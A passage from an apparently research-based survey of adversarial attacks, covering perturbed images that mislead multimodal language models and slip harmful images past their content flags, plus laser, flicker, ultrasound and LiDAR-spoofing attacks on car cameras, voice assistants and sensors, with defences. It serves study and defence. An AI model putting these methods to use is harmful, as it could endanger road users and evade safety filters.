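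Later experiments usually set a harder goal, which is to make the model describe a chosen picture, such as a street market, when it receives a slightly altered photograph of something else. The attack in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) made open models produce some wrong description in 92.1% of attempts and the chosen one in 63.3%.

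Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, tested 24 models with images made using three versions of CLIP, which matches images with text by turning both into lists of numbers. Their method, O-Attack, changes the photograph until its list resembles that of the target picture and its captions. O-Attack uses several of CLIP's earlier layers as well as its final output, which was all that previous methods compared. It also randomly switches off parts of CLIP while altering the photograph, so that the change doesn't depend on the quirks of one network.

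O-Attack could change each colour value by up to 16/255, or about 6% of the range, and never queried the target model while building an image. To score each attempt, the researchers had the target model describe both the altered photograph and the target picture. A language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counted as a success. The test used 1,000 pairs of pictures, with one attempt per pair. The table compares O-Attack with two methods from 2025 that used the same versions of CLIP.

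| Target model | M-Attack (2025) | FOA-Attack (2025) | O-Attack (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 35.0% | 77.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 42.8% | 50.2% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 38.2% | 48.3% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 37.6% | 50.1% | 85.7% |
| Seed 2.0 | 12.6% | 16.3% | 49.2% |

Seed 2.0 was the most resistant of the 24 models. Across six commercial models, O-Attack succeeded in 81.4% of attempts when the size of the change was 16/255, but in 47.7% when it was 8/255.

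The newest models in these tests were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and both still failed. Letting a model reason for longer before it answered did not reliably protect it. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack succeeded in 64% of attempts without reasoning and 70% with a high level of reasoning.

Some newer models resist older attacks better. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), models had to judge whether a picture and a text matched after an attacker had altered them. An existing attack succeeded in about 69% of attempts on each of the two small versions of GPT-4.1, compared with 33% and 47% on the small versions of GPT-5. This resistance may not last, since O-Attack succeeded more than twice as often as the 2025 methods on GPT-5.4.

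In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) improved transfer in another way. They covered parts of a photograph and recorded how a model's description changed to find where it was easiest to mislead, then concentrated the perturbation there. When they used an open model to find these areas, without querying the target, the attack succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they used the target itself, which took 121 queries per image, the rates were 97%, 85% and 70%. They tested only 100 pairs of pictures, so the differences of four to six points between the two methods could be chance.

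Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also used a lower threshold for success, a similarity of 0.3. A panel of human judges agreed with the automatic scoring in 93.7% of 300 cases. A stricter measure checked for three keywords that the researchers had chosen for each target picture. Without queries to the target model, GPT-5's description contained at least one keyword in 88% of attempts but all three in only 19%. GPT-5 usually described something like the target picture, with many of the details missing.

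Success rates from different experiments can conflict. M-Attack's success rate was 96% on GPT-5 in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's test and 29.1% on GPT-5.4 in Nie and colleagues' test, which used a stricter threshold. Either the newer version or the stricter threshold could explain the drop. On Claude, however, the rate was higher in the stricter test, at 42.8% on Claude 4.6 compared with 9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the looser one. The set-up evidently matters as much as which model is tested, so a single rate is weak evidence that one company's model is safer than another's.

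### Effects on people

People can see or hear some of these changes, and psychologists have asked whether the changes also affect human judgement. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed and colleagues built perturbations that fooled several networks at once. They showed people the altered photographs for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog. People made more mistakes when the perturbation pointed towards the wrong category. The same perturbation had less effect when turned upside down, so added noise alone can't explain the mistakes.

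In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone gave participants as long as they liked to guess which label a machine had given to an image. In eight experiments with five sets of images, participants picked the machine's label more often than chance, even for patterns that look meaningless. This shows that people can see some of what the machine responded to, but not that they would make the same mistake. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed the data and ran further experiments. They found much weaker agreement between people and machines, which depended on the choice of images and the design of the test.

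In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit. They showed people two altered versions of a photograph side by side and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, though the photograph contained no cat. People chose the version perturbed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 out of 255.

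Image perturbations have a real but small effect on people. When forced to choose between two pictures, people can show a slight bias, but it would never change what they call the object. The same kind of perturbation makes a network switch from the correct label to a wrong one, often with high confidence, and Szegedy and colleagues could do this with every image they tried.

*Audio Adversarial Examples: Attacks Using Vocal Masks* (2021) tested human listeners and five speech recognisers on the same altered recordings and compared the share of words they got wrong. With the mildest of four changes, the human error rate rose from 7% to 10%, while that of DeepSpeech, one of the recognisers, rose from 13% to 35%. With the strongest, people got 77% of the words wrong, so the change had simply made the speech hard to understand.

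### From the file to the air

In a file experiment, the system receives the attacker's file unchanged, so any errors must come from the model or the software that prepares its input, not from a faulty lens or a noisy microphone. These experiments do not test whether a camera or microphone would capture the attacker's changes. When altered audio is played aloud, the loudspeaker distorts it, the walls add echoes, and the microphone also records other sounds in the room.

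Carlini and Wagner's altered recordings stopped working when played through the air, and even a little random noise added to the file could remove the chosen sentence from the transcription. Recordings with an alteration about 15 decibels louder still worked after MP3 compression, but that test was also done on files.

Qin and colleagues prepared for the echoes by simulating rooms of different sizes, with the speaker and microphone in different places, and searching for a change that worked on average across them. In 100 simulated rooms that the search had not used, neither their ordinary masked recordings nor Carlini and Wagner's recordings produced the target sentence. The recordings made for rooms produced it in 63% to 65% of attempts. Adding masking reduced this to about 50%, and the change was no longer well hidden. Listeners heard noise in 83% of those clips, compared with 6% of the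 originals. Qin and colleagues say that their recordings did not fully work when played through real air.

Other attacks worked when played over the air, but with compromises. According to Qin and colleagues, the earliest used newly made sounds against older recognisers that were not neural networks. CommanderSong (2018) hid commands in existing audio but altered it heavily. Yakura and Sakuma's attack, from the same year, worked well for phrases of two or three words, though in one case the added sound was stronger than the original. *Imperio* (2019) went furthest, with recordings that worked in several real rooms, from metres away, and even when the microphone picked up only reflected sound. Its target combined a neural network with older statistical methods, so the result may not apply to recognisers like Lingvo or Whisper. Raina and colleagues tested their silencing sound only on files.

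Qin and colleagues cite earlier work in which image attacks needed over 16 times as much distortion to succeed in the physical world. A change as faint as the one to the panda is therefore a poor model of what an attacker could put in front of a camera.

Nie and colleagues also tested uploaded files, with no sensor involved. They used violent, sexual, shocking and illegal images that a model was supposed to flag. GPT-5.5 flagged 76.3% of the originals and 9.1% of the altered versions. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 65.7% and 1.0%, respectively.

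## Bench experiments on cameras and microphones

Bench experiments, unlike file experiments, put a real camera or microphone between the attacker and the model, so the attacker can only send light or sound to the device and cannot edit what it records. Most of this work takes place in laboratories and on rooftops, though some researchers have gone on to test a car moving slowly on closed ground.

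### Dazzling

The simplest way to attack a camera is to shine a bright light at it. Each cell of the image sensor can hold only a limited charge. Once a cell is full, it outputs the maximum value, usually 255, however much more light arrives. *Rolling Colors* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a study of laser attacks on traffic-light recognition, describes the reading as min(*x* + *l*, 255), where *x* is the normal value and *l* is the light the attacker adds.

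Suppose a cloud has a value of 200 and a dark sign in front of it has a value of 120. If the attacker adds 100 to both, the cloud is capped at 255 and the sign rises to 220, so the difference shrinks from 80 to 35. If the attacker adds 150, both become 255 and the sign disappears from the data. Software can't restore it, because many different scenes would have produced the same white patch.

A laser of a single colour can turn the whole picture white. The colour filters over the camera's cells are imperfect, so red and blue cells also respond to green light. In one sensor that Yan and colleagues describe, the red and blue cells convert less than 10% of green light into charge, compared with 60% for green cells, but a strong enough green laser still fills them.

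Charge can also spill into neighbouring cells, and the lens scatters some of the light, so the white patch is often larger than the light source. Ordinary headlights can cause this. In a night test reported in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a parked car's high beams kept an object detector from detecting the car at all, even through a clean lens cover.

The camera empties the cells before each exposure, so at 30 frames a second they can recover from saturation within about a thirtieth of a second of the light going off. Automatic exposure control takes longer to recover. It darkens the picture in response to the glare, so the next few frames may be too dark until it readjusts. A light that keeps changing can prevent it from settling. A laser powerful enough to burn the cells damages them permanently.

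In *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues (2015) describe laboratory attacks on car sensors using inexpensive equipment. They blinded a Mobileye driver-assistance camera and disrupted its automatic exposure control. They also sent false echoes to an ibeo LiDAR, making it detect objects that were not there.

Dazzling a camera is easy, but software can detect it fairly easily by flagging frames that are mostly white. Yan and colleagues point out that a car with a map may also detect a missing traffic light and slow down. An attacker who wants the car to continue with a wrong reading has to change part of the picture and leave the rest intact.

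### Stripes from a rolling shutter

A brief flash of light can alter just part of a picture because most consumer and car cameras have a rolling shutter, which starts recording each row slightly after the one above it. In a sensor with 1,000 rows that start 20 microseconds apart, the last row starts about 20 milliseconds after the first. A 2-millisecond flash coincides with the start of 2,000/20 = 100 rows, so it leaves a bright stripe across a tenth of the picture. The other rows record the scene as usual.

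This calculation treats each exposure as instantaneous, but each row collects light for some time, and the exposures of neighbouring rows overlap. If each row collects light for 1 millisecond, the flash reaches (2 + 1)/0.02 = 150 rows. The flash lights the middle 50 rows for their whole exposure, and the stripe fades out over 50 rows on either side. If each row collects light for 10 milliseconds, the flash reaches 600 rows but takes up at most a fifth of any row's exposure, so the stripe becomes a broad, faint band.

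Sayles, Hooda and colleagues, in *Invisible Perturbations* (2021), write the brightness of a pixel in row *y* as

*I* = *I*_ambient + *I*_lamp · *g*(*y*)

*I*_ambient is the pixel's brightness under the ordinary light, *I*_lamp is the brightness the attacker's lamp adds when it is fully on for the whole exposure, and *g*(*y*) is the lamp's average output while row *y* collects light. In the example, *g* reaches 1 with the 1-millisecond exposure but only 0.2 with the 10-millisecond one. Because the formula is differentiable, an attacker can use gradients to search for a flicker that misleads a model, much as in the file experiments. However, the flicker can only produce horizontal stripes, each with one tint.

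The attacker also has to match the camera's timing. If the flicker pattern takes 0.1 milliseconds longer to repeat than the camera takes between frames, the stripes move five rows each frame, or about 150 rows a second at 30 frames a second. The model then receives a different picture with each frame. Matching the frame rate keeps the stripes still, but the attacker doesn't know where in the picture they will land.

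### Flickering lamps

People can't see flicker above roughly 50 to 90 cycles a second, so a lamp can look steady while it fills a camera's picture with stripes. Sayles and colleagues lit a coffee mug with flickering LEDs and photographed it with a phone, aiming to make an image classifier label the mug as perfume. It did so in 84% of 167 photographs taken from different viewpoints with an exposure of 1/2000 of a second. Because the position of the stripes was unknown, they had searched for a pattern that worked on average across all positions.

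The researchers could not reliably produce whatever wrong label they chose. In simulation, stripes caused a street sign to be labeled a monitor 99% of the time, but caused a rifle to be labeled binoculars only 35% of the time. They expected the attack to be most useful indoors or in low light, for example if someone took control of a smart bulb near a home security camera.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the idea outdoors in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*. Their system, GhostStripe, lights a road sign with LEDs and tracks the approaching car. As the sign grows in the camera's picture, the system adjusts their flicker so that the stripes keep covering the sign in the same way.

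The basic version requires no access to the car, but the attacker can't choose what the sign will be mistaken for. In tests with a stop sign and a car driving at about 10 km/h, it caused a wrong label in an average of 81.5% of frames as a white-box attack and 73.4% as a black-box attack. Flicker without the timing control caused errors in 54.5% of frames, but the label kept changing, and the most common wrong label appeared in only 22.4% of frames. A car's software might well treat such changing labels as a fault.

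A second version uses a sensor clipped to the camera's power cable to detect when each frame starts. This keeps the stripes in place, and on average about 83% of frames received the label Guo and colleagues chose, a priority-road sign. They suggest that a dishonest mechanic could install the sensor. The often-quoted success rates of 94% and 97% come from the best single run of each version.

The attack worked less well on some signs than on others. With a stationary camera 16 metres away, the basic version caused errors on a yield sign in 54.8% of frames as a white-box attack and in none as a black-box attack. The sign's triangular shape probably makes it harder to attack. All these rates apply to a classifier that Guo and colleagues trained on German signs, not to the software of any car on sale.

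### Lasers aimed at the camera

A lamp lights the whole sign, whereas a laser can shine straight into the lens from much farther away. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which laser stripes overlaid on recorded images made a detector miss up to 75% of objects. Yan and colleagues aimed to make recognition software classify a red traffic light as green, or the reverse.

The laser stripe has to cover the whole traffic light in the image. A stripe that covers only part of the light breaks up its outline, and the detector may miss it altogether. Full coverage tints the lamps but leaves the detector's confidence almost unchanged. Red lasers made green lights look red over a fairly wide range of brightness. Making red lights look green was less predictable, and the brightness levels that worked seemed almost random.

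Researchers first tested the attack on traffic-light recognition with five stationary cameras and two open-source recognition systems. On average, the software mistook red for green in 20.5% of attempts and green for red in 45.0%. It failed to detect any traffic light in another 34.6% of attempts on red lights and 26.8% of attempts on green lights. The most vulnerable camera used a sensor that Tesla has reportedly fitted to its cars. With that camera, the software mistook red for green in 30% of attempts and green for red in 86%.

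Yan and colleagues then tested the attack on a moving car with and without the difficulty of aiming. With the laser inside the car, where aiming was easy, the software misread the traffic light over several consecutive frames in 23 of 27 drives. With a person aiming by hand from the roadside, the laser stayed on the camera in 77 of 88 drives, but the attack succeeded in only 25 of the 88 (28.4%). The software read red as green in 16 of 38 drives and green as red in 9 of 50, the opposite of the pattern in the stationary tests. Yan and colleagues attribute the lower overall success rate to the unsteady beam.

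In *L-HAWK* (2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues combined a laser with an adversarial patch. An ordinary patch affects every passing car, so someone is more likely to notice. L-HAWK's patch is designed to do nothing until a laser puts a coloured stripe over it in the image from one car's camera.

In simulation, designing only the patch gave an average success rate of 15.2%, and designing the patch and the stripe together raised it to 41.8%. The rate reached 94.4% when the search also included how a real lens scatters laser light, though none of these three rates comes from a moving car. Liu and colleagues measured the scatter by subtracting frames recorded before the laser came on from frames recorded afterwards.

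In a test with a moving car and a laser about 50 metres away, the reported average success rate for hiding and appearing attacks was 91.9%. This rate covers only the best run of 50 consecutive frames in each video, which lasts less than two seconds. Over the best 150 frames, the average falls to about 71%. The appearing attacks account for most of the drop, with rates of 17% to 71% depending on the detector.

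The table gives the conditions for each result.

| Study | Camera | Distance | Light | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sayles and colleagues | Samsung Galaxy S7 phone | Several viewpoints around a mug | Ambient light plus the attacker's LEDs | Chosen label in 84% of photographs |
| Yan and colleagues | AR0132AT, on a car at up to 20 km/h | Laser 40–80 m from the car | Enclosed field | Wrong colour in 28.4% of drives |
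| Guo and colleagues | AR023ZWDR, on a car at about 10 km/h | Sign 10–32 m from the camera | Partly cloudy daytime | Wrong label in 73–82% of frames (basic version) |
| Liu and colleagues | Hikvision dashcam, on a car at 5 km/h | Laser 50 m from the car, patch 1–15 m | About 511 lux, like a well-lit office | 91.9% of frames in the best run of 50 |

### Aim, daylight and exposure time

Four teams using different cameras produced the stripes expected from the shutter's timing, and their simulations looked much like the photographs, so there is little doubt about the physics. Whether an attacker could use the stripes on a road is much less certain, because several conditions would have to be favourable at once.

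Laser attacks succeeded less often as the car sped up, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the laser missing the camera more often. Hiding attacks worked in every usable frame at 10 km/h and in 84% at 50 km/h, while the success rate of appearing attacks fell from 85% to 52%. With a stationary camera, angle mattered more than distance. The average success rate fell from 70% to 63% when the laser was moved from 10 to 30 metres away, but from 87% to 35% when it was moved from 15 to 45 degrees off the camera's axis. For an attacker at the roadside, this angle starts small and grows as the car approaches.

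Bright daylight overwhelms the added light. In a one-tenth-scale model of a road, GhostStripe became less effective as the surroundings got brighter. Guo and colleagues suggest that an attacker might have to avoid signs in direct sun, where light levels usually exceed 100,000 lux. Liu and colleagues reported that light levels made little difference, but their brightest test was at 2,237 lux, less than a fortieth of direct sunlight.

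Long exposures blur the stripes, as the worked example shows. Sayles and colleagues' attack worked best at exposures of 1/750 of a second or shorter and stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250. At 1/500 of a second, GhostStripe worked well only within the equivalent of 17.5 metres, and at 1/250 it could no longer produce the chosen label. Guo and colleagues argue that this is no obstacle, because cameras on moving cars need short exposures to avoid motion blur. However, some car cameras use longer exposures so that flickering LED signals don't appear to be off.

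On a bright day, the camera's short exposure keeps the stripes sharp, but the attacker's light is weak compared with the sun. At dusk the light stands out more, but the camera may lengthen its exposure, which blurs the stripes. Overcast days and well-lit streets at night may be the best conditions for an attack, though nobody has mapped the range of conditions in which it works on an ordinary road.

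The attacker also has to know the camera's frame rate and have some access to the recognition model or a similar one. The attacker could buy the same kind of car and measure the frame rate, but the recognition model is harder to obtain.

Changing the shutter would remove the weakness. A global shutter exposes all rows at once, so a flash brightens the whole frame instead of leaving a stripe. Yan and colleagues also simulated a sensor that exposes its rows in random order, which scattered the stripe over the picture and made the attack ineffective. The sensor could also start each frame at a random row, which would make the stripe jump around. Both changes would have to come from sensor manufacturers.

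### Infrared light and lit-up traffic lights

Flicker is one way to hide light from people. Another is to use infrared, which people can't see but silicon image sensors can record. The red, green and blue filters over the sensor's cells all let some infrared through. After the camera adjusts its colours, the infrared often appears purple or magenta.

Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Reflections*, shone an infrared laser at part of a traffic sign so that the reflection formed a coloured patch in the camera's picture, while a driver would have seen an ordinary sign. They tested the attack on four infrared-sensitive cameras and two sign-recognition designs. It succeeded up to 100% of the time indoors with everything stationary, and at least 80.5% of the time outdoors with a moving vehicle. Because the attacker aims at the sign, they don't have to keep the laser on a small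 lens in a moving car.

Most ordinary colour cameras have a filter that blocks infrared light. Guo and colleagues note that the infrared attack works only on cameras without one. Manufacturers may leave the filter out to improve night vision, so the risk depends on a design choice that buyers usually can't check. The filter doesn't stop attacks that use visible lasers or flickering LEDs. A filter that blocked a green laser would also block some of the light from a green traffic signal.

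In *On the Vulnerability of Traffic Light Recognition Systems to Laser Illumination Attacks*, Bhupathiraju, Sugawara and colleagues (2024) studied attacks that point a laser at the traffic light instead of the camera. The signal's cover and the surfaces behind it scatter the laser light, which can make an unlit lamp look lit. The target stays still, which removes the main difficulty in Yan and colleagues' roadside test. However, anyone nearby can see visible laser light on the signal, and it affects every camera facing that way.

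### Scratches and tape

An attacker who can touch the camera doesn't need to be present when the attack happens. Researchers studied small scratches on a lens or its protective cover. Such a scratch has little effect in even light, but it scatters a bright, compact light into a streak. That light can come from another car's headlights at night or from sunlight glinting off bodywork by day.

The streak interferes with software that estimates distance from a single camera. One picture doesn't contain enough information to determine distances, so the software relies on clues such as outlines, shading and where an object meets the ground. A streak across the car ahead changes these clues. The attacker designs the scratch in advance, using recordings of traffic and a model similar to the target, and can't adjust it later.

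He and colleagues first simulated the streaks on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. They measured how far the scratch moved three models' distance estimates, as a percentage of the true distance. The largest shifts made a car appear 32% closer or 36% farther away, both at night. Random scratches moved the average estimate by less than 8%. Scratches designed on some scenes kept between 24% and 92% of their effect on other scenes with different cars in similar positions. Models that detect whole vehicles in three dimensions were less affected, with average shifts of at most 8.5%.

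The physical test used two cameras mounted side by side, one with a clean cover and one with a scratched cover, and took the clean camera's distance estimate as the reference. With a parked car, the scratch changed the estimated distance by up to 10.7% in daylight and 16.9% at night. When the car's headlights pointed straight at the scratched camera, the scratch caused them to dazzle it, and the detector lost the car in every frame, compared with 6.1% of frames through the clean cover.

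They also recorded a car driving towards the cameras. The effect was strongest when the car was about 20 metres away, where the estimated distance rose to about 26 metres in the worst case. An overestimate of 6 metres could delay braking, but the cameras stood on tripods and no vehicle acted on the estimates. The direction of the error could change with the light. In one model, the same scratch made the car appear farther away by day and closer at night. This makes the attack hard to control, although an unpredictable error may still be dangerous.

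An attacker can also alter what reaches a car's camera or LiDAR by placing a specific kind of tape over the sensor. Researchers from Munich presented this attack in August 2026 in *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors*. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, notes that it requires physical contact, but that both sensors are accessible from outside and owners rarely inspect them. The same applies to scratches, which also look like ordinary wear and are harder to fix, since a scratched cover has to be replaced while tape can be removed.

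### Sending speech to a microphone without sound people can hear

Attacks on microphones can also use light. In *Light Commands* (2020), Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues aimed a laser at the small opening of a microphone and varied its brightness to follow the waveform of a spoken command. The light slightly warms the microphone's thin membrane and the air around it, which makes the membrane move as the brightness changes. The light can also disturb the electronics directly. In either case, the output voltage follows the brightness as it would normally follow air pressure, so the speech software receives the command as if someone had spoken it.

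"Light Commands" describes experiments that used lasers to send commands to the microphones of devices running Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri, Google Assistant and Facebook's Portal. The researchers controlled some of these devices from as far as 110 metres away, and in one demonstration they aimed the laser from another building. Many devices carried out commands without checking who had given them, so an attacker could open garage doors, unlock front doors and start cars linked to the owner's account. The attack requires a clear line to the microphone and precise aim, which is easier when the target is stationary, such as a smart speaker on a windowsill.

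Ultrasound reaches the microphone as real vibration at frequencies above 20,000 cycles a second, too high for people to hear. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017) used it in *DolphinAttack*, which exploits a small imperfection in microphones. An ideal microphone's output is proportional to the incoming sound *s*. A real one is closer to

output = *a*·*s* + *b*·*s*²

where *b* is much smaller than *a*. The attacker plays an ultrasonic tone whose strength follows the speech *m*(*t*), so that *s* = (1 + *m*(*t*))·cos(ω*t*), where ω sets the pitch of the tone. Squaring this gives

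*s*² = ½(1 + 2*m* + *m*²) + ½(1 + *m*)²·cos(2ω*t*)

The last term and *a*·*s* are both ultrasonic, so the microphone's circuits filter them out. This leaves a constant, the speech *m* and a weaker distortion, *m*². The command therefore appears as audible speech only inside the microphone.

Zhang and colleagues gave silent ultrasonic commands to Siri, Google Now, Alexa and other assistants. They made an iPhone start a video call, switched a phone to airplane mode and changed the navigation system of an Audi. The commands worked from at most about 1.75 metres away. Playing the ultrasound louder makes it audible as speech, because the loudspeaker distorts the signal in much the same way as the microphone. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018) avoided this in *Inaudible Voice Commands* by dividing the signal among several loudspeakers, and reached 25 feet (about 7.6 metres).

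Light Commands and DolphinAttack tested commercial products, so they are stronger evidence than a test on a laboratory model. But they are several years old, and manufacturers may have changed the devices since. In both attacks, the speech model correctly transcribes the command it receives from the microphone, so training it to resist adversarial examples wouldn't help.

Fixes have to address either the microphone or what happens after transcription. A cover that blocks the direct path to the microphone's opening but lets air through makes the laser attack harder. A device with several microphones can compare their signals, since a voice in the room reaches them all while a narrow beam may reach only one. Asking for a PIN before unlocking a door limits the damage from any false command. The distortion *m*² can reveal an ultrasound attack, because it leaves a trace at very low frequencies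 that ordinary speech doesn't. Roy and colleagues used this trace to detect injected commands by changing only the software.

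## Laser experiments on LiDAR, from the bench to a moving vehicle

An attacker who changes the delay of a LiDAR's echo changes the distance that the sensor calculates. Light covers about 0.3 metres in a nanosecond, and the echo from a car 30 metres away takes 200 nanoseconds to arrive. If the sensor instead records a forged echo that arrives 100 nanoseconds later, the distance becomes

*d* = (0.3 × 300)/2 = 45 metres

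and that point on the car appears 15 metres farther away than it is.

The forged pulse has to be stronger than the real echo, or the sensor will use the real one. This is usually easy, because the sensor's pulse scatters off the car in many directions and little of it returns, whereas the attacker's laser shines straight into the sensor. The sensor places each point along the line it is scanning at that moment, so the attacker can move a point nearer or farther but not sideways.

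### Injection, removal and timing

In an appearing attack on a LiDAR, the attacker injects false points in the shape of a car, a person or a wall. In a hiding attack, the attacker removes points from a real object by overwriting their distances, until too little of its shape is left to detect. One way is to make the points appear extremely close, because most LiDARs discard anything nearer than a minimum range, where their measurements are unreliable.

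An attacker who wants a false object to appear closer than the attacker's equipment has to predict when the LiDAR will fire. Suppose the attacker is 20 metres away and wants a false point at 5 metres. An echo from 5 metres returns 33 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fires, but the LiDAR's pulse takes 67 nanoseconds to reach the attacker, and the attacker's pulse takes another 67 to travel back. The attacker must therefore fire about 33 nanoseconds before the LiDAR does.

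A synchronised attack detects some of the LiDAR's pulses and uses the sensor's known scan pattern to predict the rest. An unsynchronised attack does not need to predict pulses. In the relay attack that Petit and colleagues demonstrated in 2015, for example, the attacker sends the LiDAR's own pulses back to it, so the false objects cannot appear closer to the sensor than the attacker is.

### Early results from one older sensor

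Shin and colleagues published the first synchronised attack in 2017, but it could inject only about ten points. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-Based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao and colleagues raised this to 60, and in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), Sun and colleagues reached 200. Both papers reported that these few points were enough to make a detector register a vehicle.

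A real car just ahead produces about 2,000 points across 15 degrees of the scan, but the attackers' equipment at the time covered only about 8 degrees. Both attacks therefore relied on weaknesses in the detector. Cao and colleagues had white-box knowledge of a neural network and used it to search for a pattern that would trigger a false detection. Sun and colleagues used a black-box attack, with points arranged like the surface of a vehicle.

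Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues pointed out in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023) that the two studies had the same limitations. Both used the Velodyne VLP-16, a rotating LiDAR from 2016, and both assumed that an attacker could put each false point exactly where the plan required, which nobody had measured. Their results are evidence about the detectors and about one sensor, but later researchers often took it as standard that an attacker could place 200 points freely.

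### Nine sensors compared

Sato and colleagues tested nine LiDARs from seven manufacturers, released between 2016 and 2021. Three were older Velodyne models and six were newer designs that combine more of the electronics on a chip. They first measured how many points they could add to or remove from the sensors' output. They then applied the measured effects to recorded driving scenes and ran five object detectors on the results. They also tested one of the detectors, PointPillars, in five versions trained on different driving datasets.

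Researchers with better optics and electronics injected more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16's point cloud, compared with 4,000 in the best earlier work. They could draw a car, a person or a line of text. An attacker with this much control doesn't need to exploit a weakness in the detector, because the false points can reproduce the whole visible surface of a car.

However, the VLP-16 was the only one of the nine sensors on which the researchers could place points in a chosen pattern. The other two Velodyne models fire two or eight lasers at once. The attacker's beam is too wide to spoof one of these lasers without spoofing the others, so the false points appear in groups at the same distance. All six newer sensors have features that prevent the attacker from predicting the pulses. Manufacturers added these features to stop nearby LiDARs from interfering with one another, not to stop attackers.

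Five of the six LiDARs vary the time between pulses at random. If the firing time is uncertain by 20 nanoseconds, a false point can land up to 3 metres from its intended position, enough to scatter the points meant to form the flat back of a car. The sixth, the Hesai XT32, appears to use a pulse fingerprint. It sends two pulses for each measurement, varies the gap between them and accepts only echoes with the right gap. Sato and colleagues inferred this from measurements because Hesai had not published the details.

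The table gives the main results for the seven sensors measured in most detail. The last column shows the share of points that the attack removed from the part of the scan it reached.

| Sensor | Relevant feature | False points injected | Real points removed without synchronising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | 78.1% |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | Two lasers fire at once | 9,711 | 72.2% |
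| Ouster OS1-32 | Random timing, unusual wavelength | 28 | 43.8%, over less than 1 degree |
| RoboSense Helios | Random timing | 3,203 | 24.8% |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | 79.9% |
| Intel L515 | Random timing | 321 | 91.3% |
| Hesai XT32 | Fingerprint | 113 | 2.1% |

The newer features prevented attackers from creating chosen patterns of false points, but they didn't block all false points. The Horizon recorded more false points than the VLP-16, though at random distances. The Ouster's good result may be due more to its wavelength than to its timing. The researchers could not buy a powerful enough laser at that wavelength, and they expected this protection to weaken if more manufacturers adopted it.

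### The detector's training data matters too

Sato and colleagues tested whether detectors would still mistake scattered points for a car, using 15 scenes with a false car 0 to 14 metres ahead. The five detectors reported the car in 80% to 100% of attempts when the points had the small placement errors the team had measured on the VLP-16. The random timing of the newer sensors reduced the average rate to between 16% and 34%, depending on the detector.

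PointPillars was far more vulnerable when trained on some datasets than on others. Under random timing, it detected the false car in an average of 10% of attempts when trained on data from Baidu's Apollo project and 16% when trained on Waymo's, compared with 90% for the Lyft dataset and 100% for nuScenes. The Lyft and nuScenes versions could detect a car from as few as ten points, which helps when another vehicle blocks most of the view but also makes a false car easier to create.

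For the same reason, a fingerprint as simple as the XT32's reduced the success of injection by only about 3% on average. It rejects most false pulses, but about a hundred still have the right gap by chance, which is enough to fool a sensitive detector. Removal attacks had the opposite pattern. The versions trained on Lyft and nuScenes were the hardest to hide a car from, because they could detect it from a few surviving points. Making a detector less sensitive to false cars may therefore make real cars easier to hide.

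### Removing objects without predicting the pulses

Shin and colleagues had also tried to hide an object in 2017 by shining a strong continuous laser into a LiDAR. This made a 41 by 42 centimetre metal plate disappear for less than four seconds. Later removal attacks were more effective, but they depend on synchronisation, so they fail against LiDARs with random timing.

Sato and colleagues combined the two approaches in what they call high-frequency removal. The attacker sends short pulses more often than the LiDAR does, so at least one false pulse arrives during every measurement. It arrives at a random moment, so the LiDAR records a random distance instead of the real one. The attacker doesn't need to know when the LiDAR will fire, so varying the firing time doesn't prevent the attack. The points that made up an object scatter along their lines of sight, leaving noise in place of its outline.

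The attack removed more than 5,000 points in an area of 10 by 10 metres. In an outdoor test, Apollo's detector missed all five parked cars in the area for more than ten seconds. The area is almost 600 times that of the metal plate, but the two tests are not strictly comparable because an attack covers a range of angles, and the same range covers more ground farther from the sensor.

The Helios lost only a quarter of its points because the laser covered only the middle of its unusually tall field of view. In that middle part, where other vehicles appear, the attack removed about as many points as it did on other sensors. The attack was less effective on the XT32 because few of the false pulses matched its fingerprint.

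The researchers also applied these effects in a driving simulator, where Apollo's software drove a vehicle towards a parked car at 40 km/h. When the attack began at least 18 metres from the parked car, the vehicle hit it in all ten runs with each of the VLP-16, VLP-32c and Helios. When the attack began at 10 metres, the vehicle hit the car in one of 30 runs, presumably because the software had already detected the car and started to brake. With the XT32, there were no collisions at any distance.

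A more complex fingerprint would be harder to match, but it needs more pulses for each measurement. The LiDAR can't emit more light, because its total output has to stay safe for people's eyes. If it divides the same energy among four pulses, each has a quarter of the strength. The light returning from a large surface weakens with the square of the distance, so the sensor's range would drop by roughly half. Random timing doesn't reduce the range, and Sato and colleagues recommend varying the timing as much as possible.

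### Attacks on a car at up to 60 km/h

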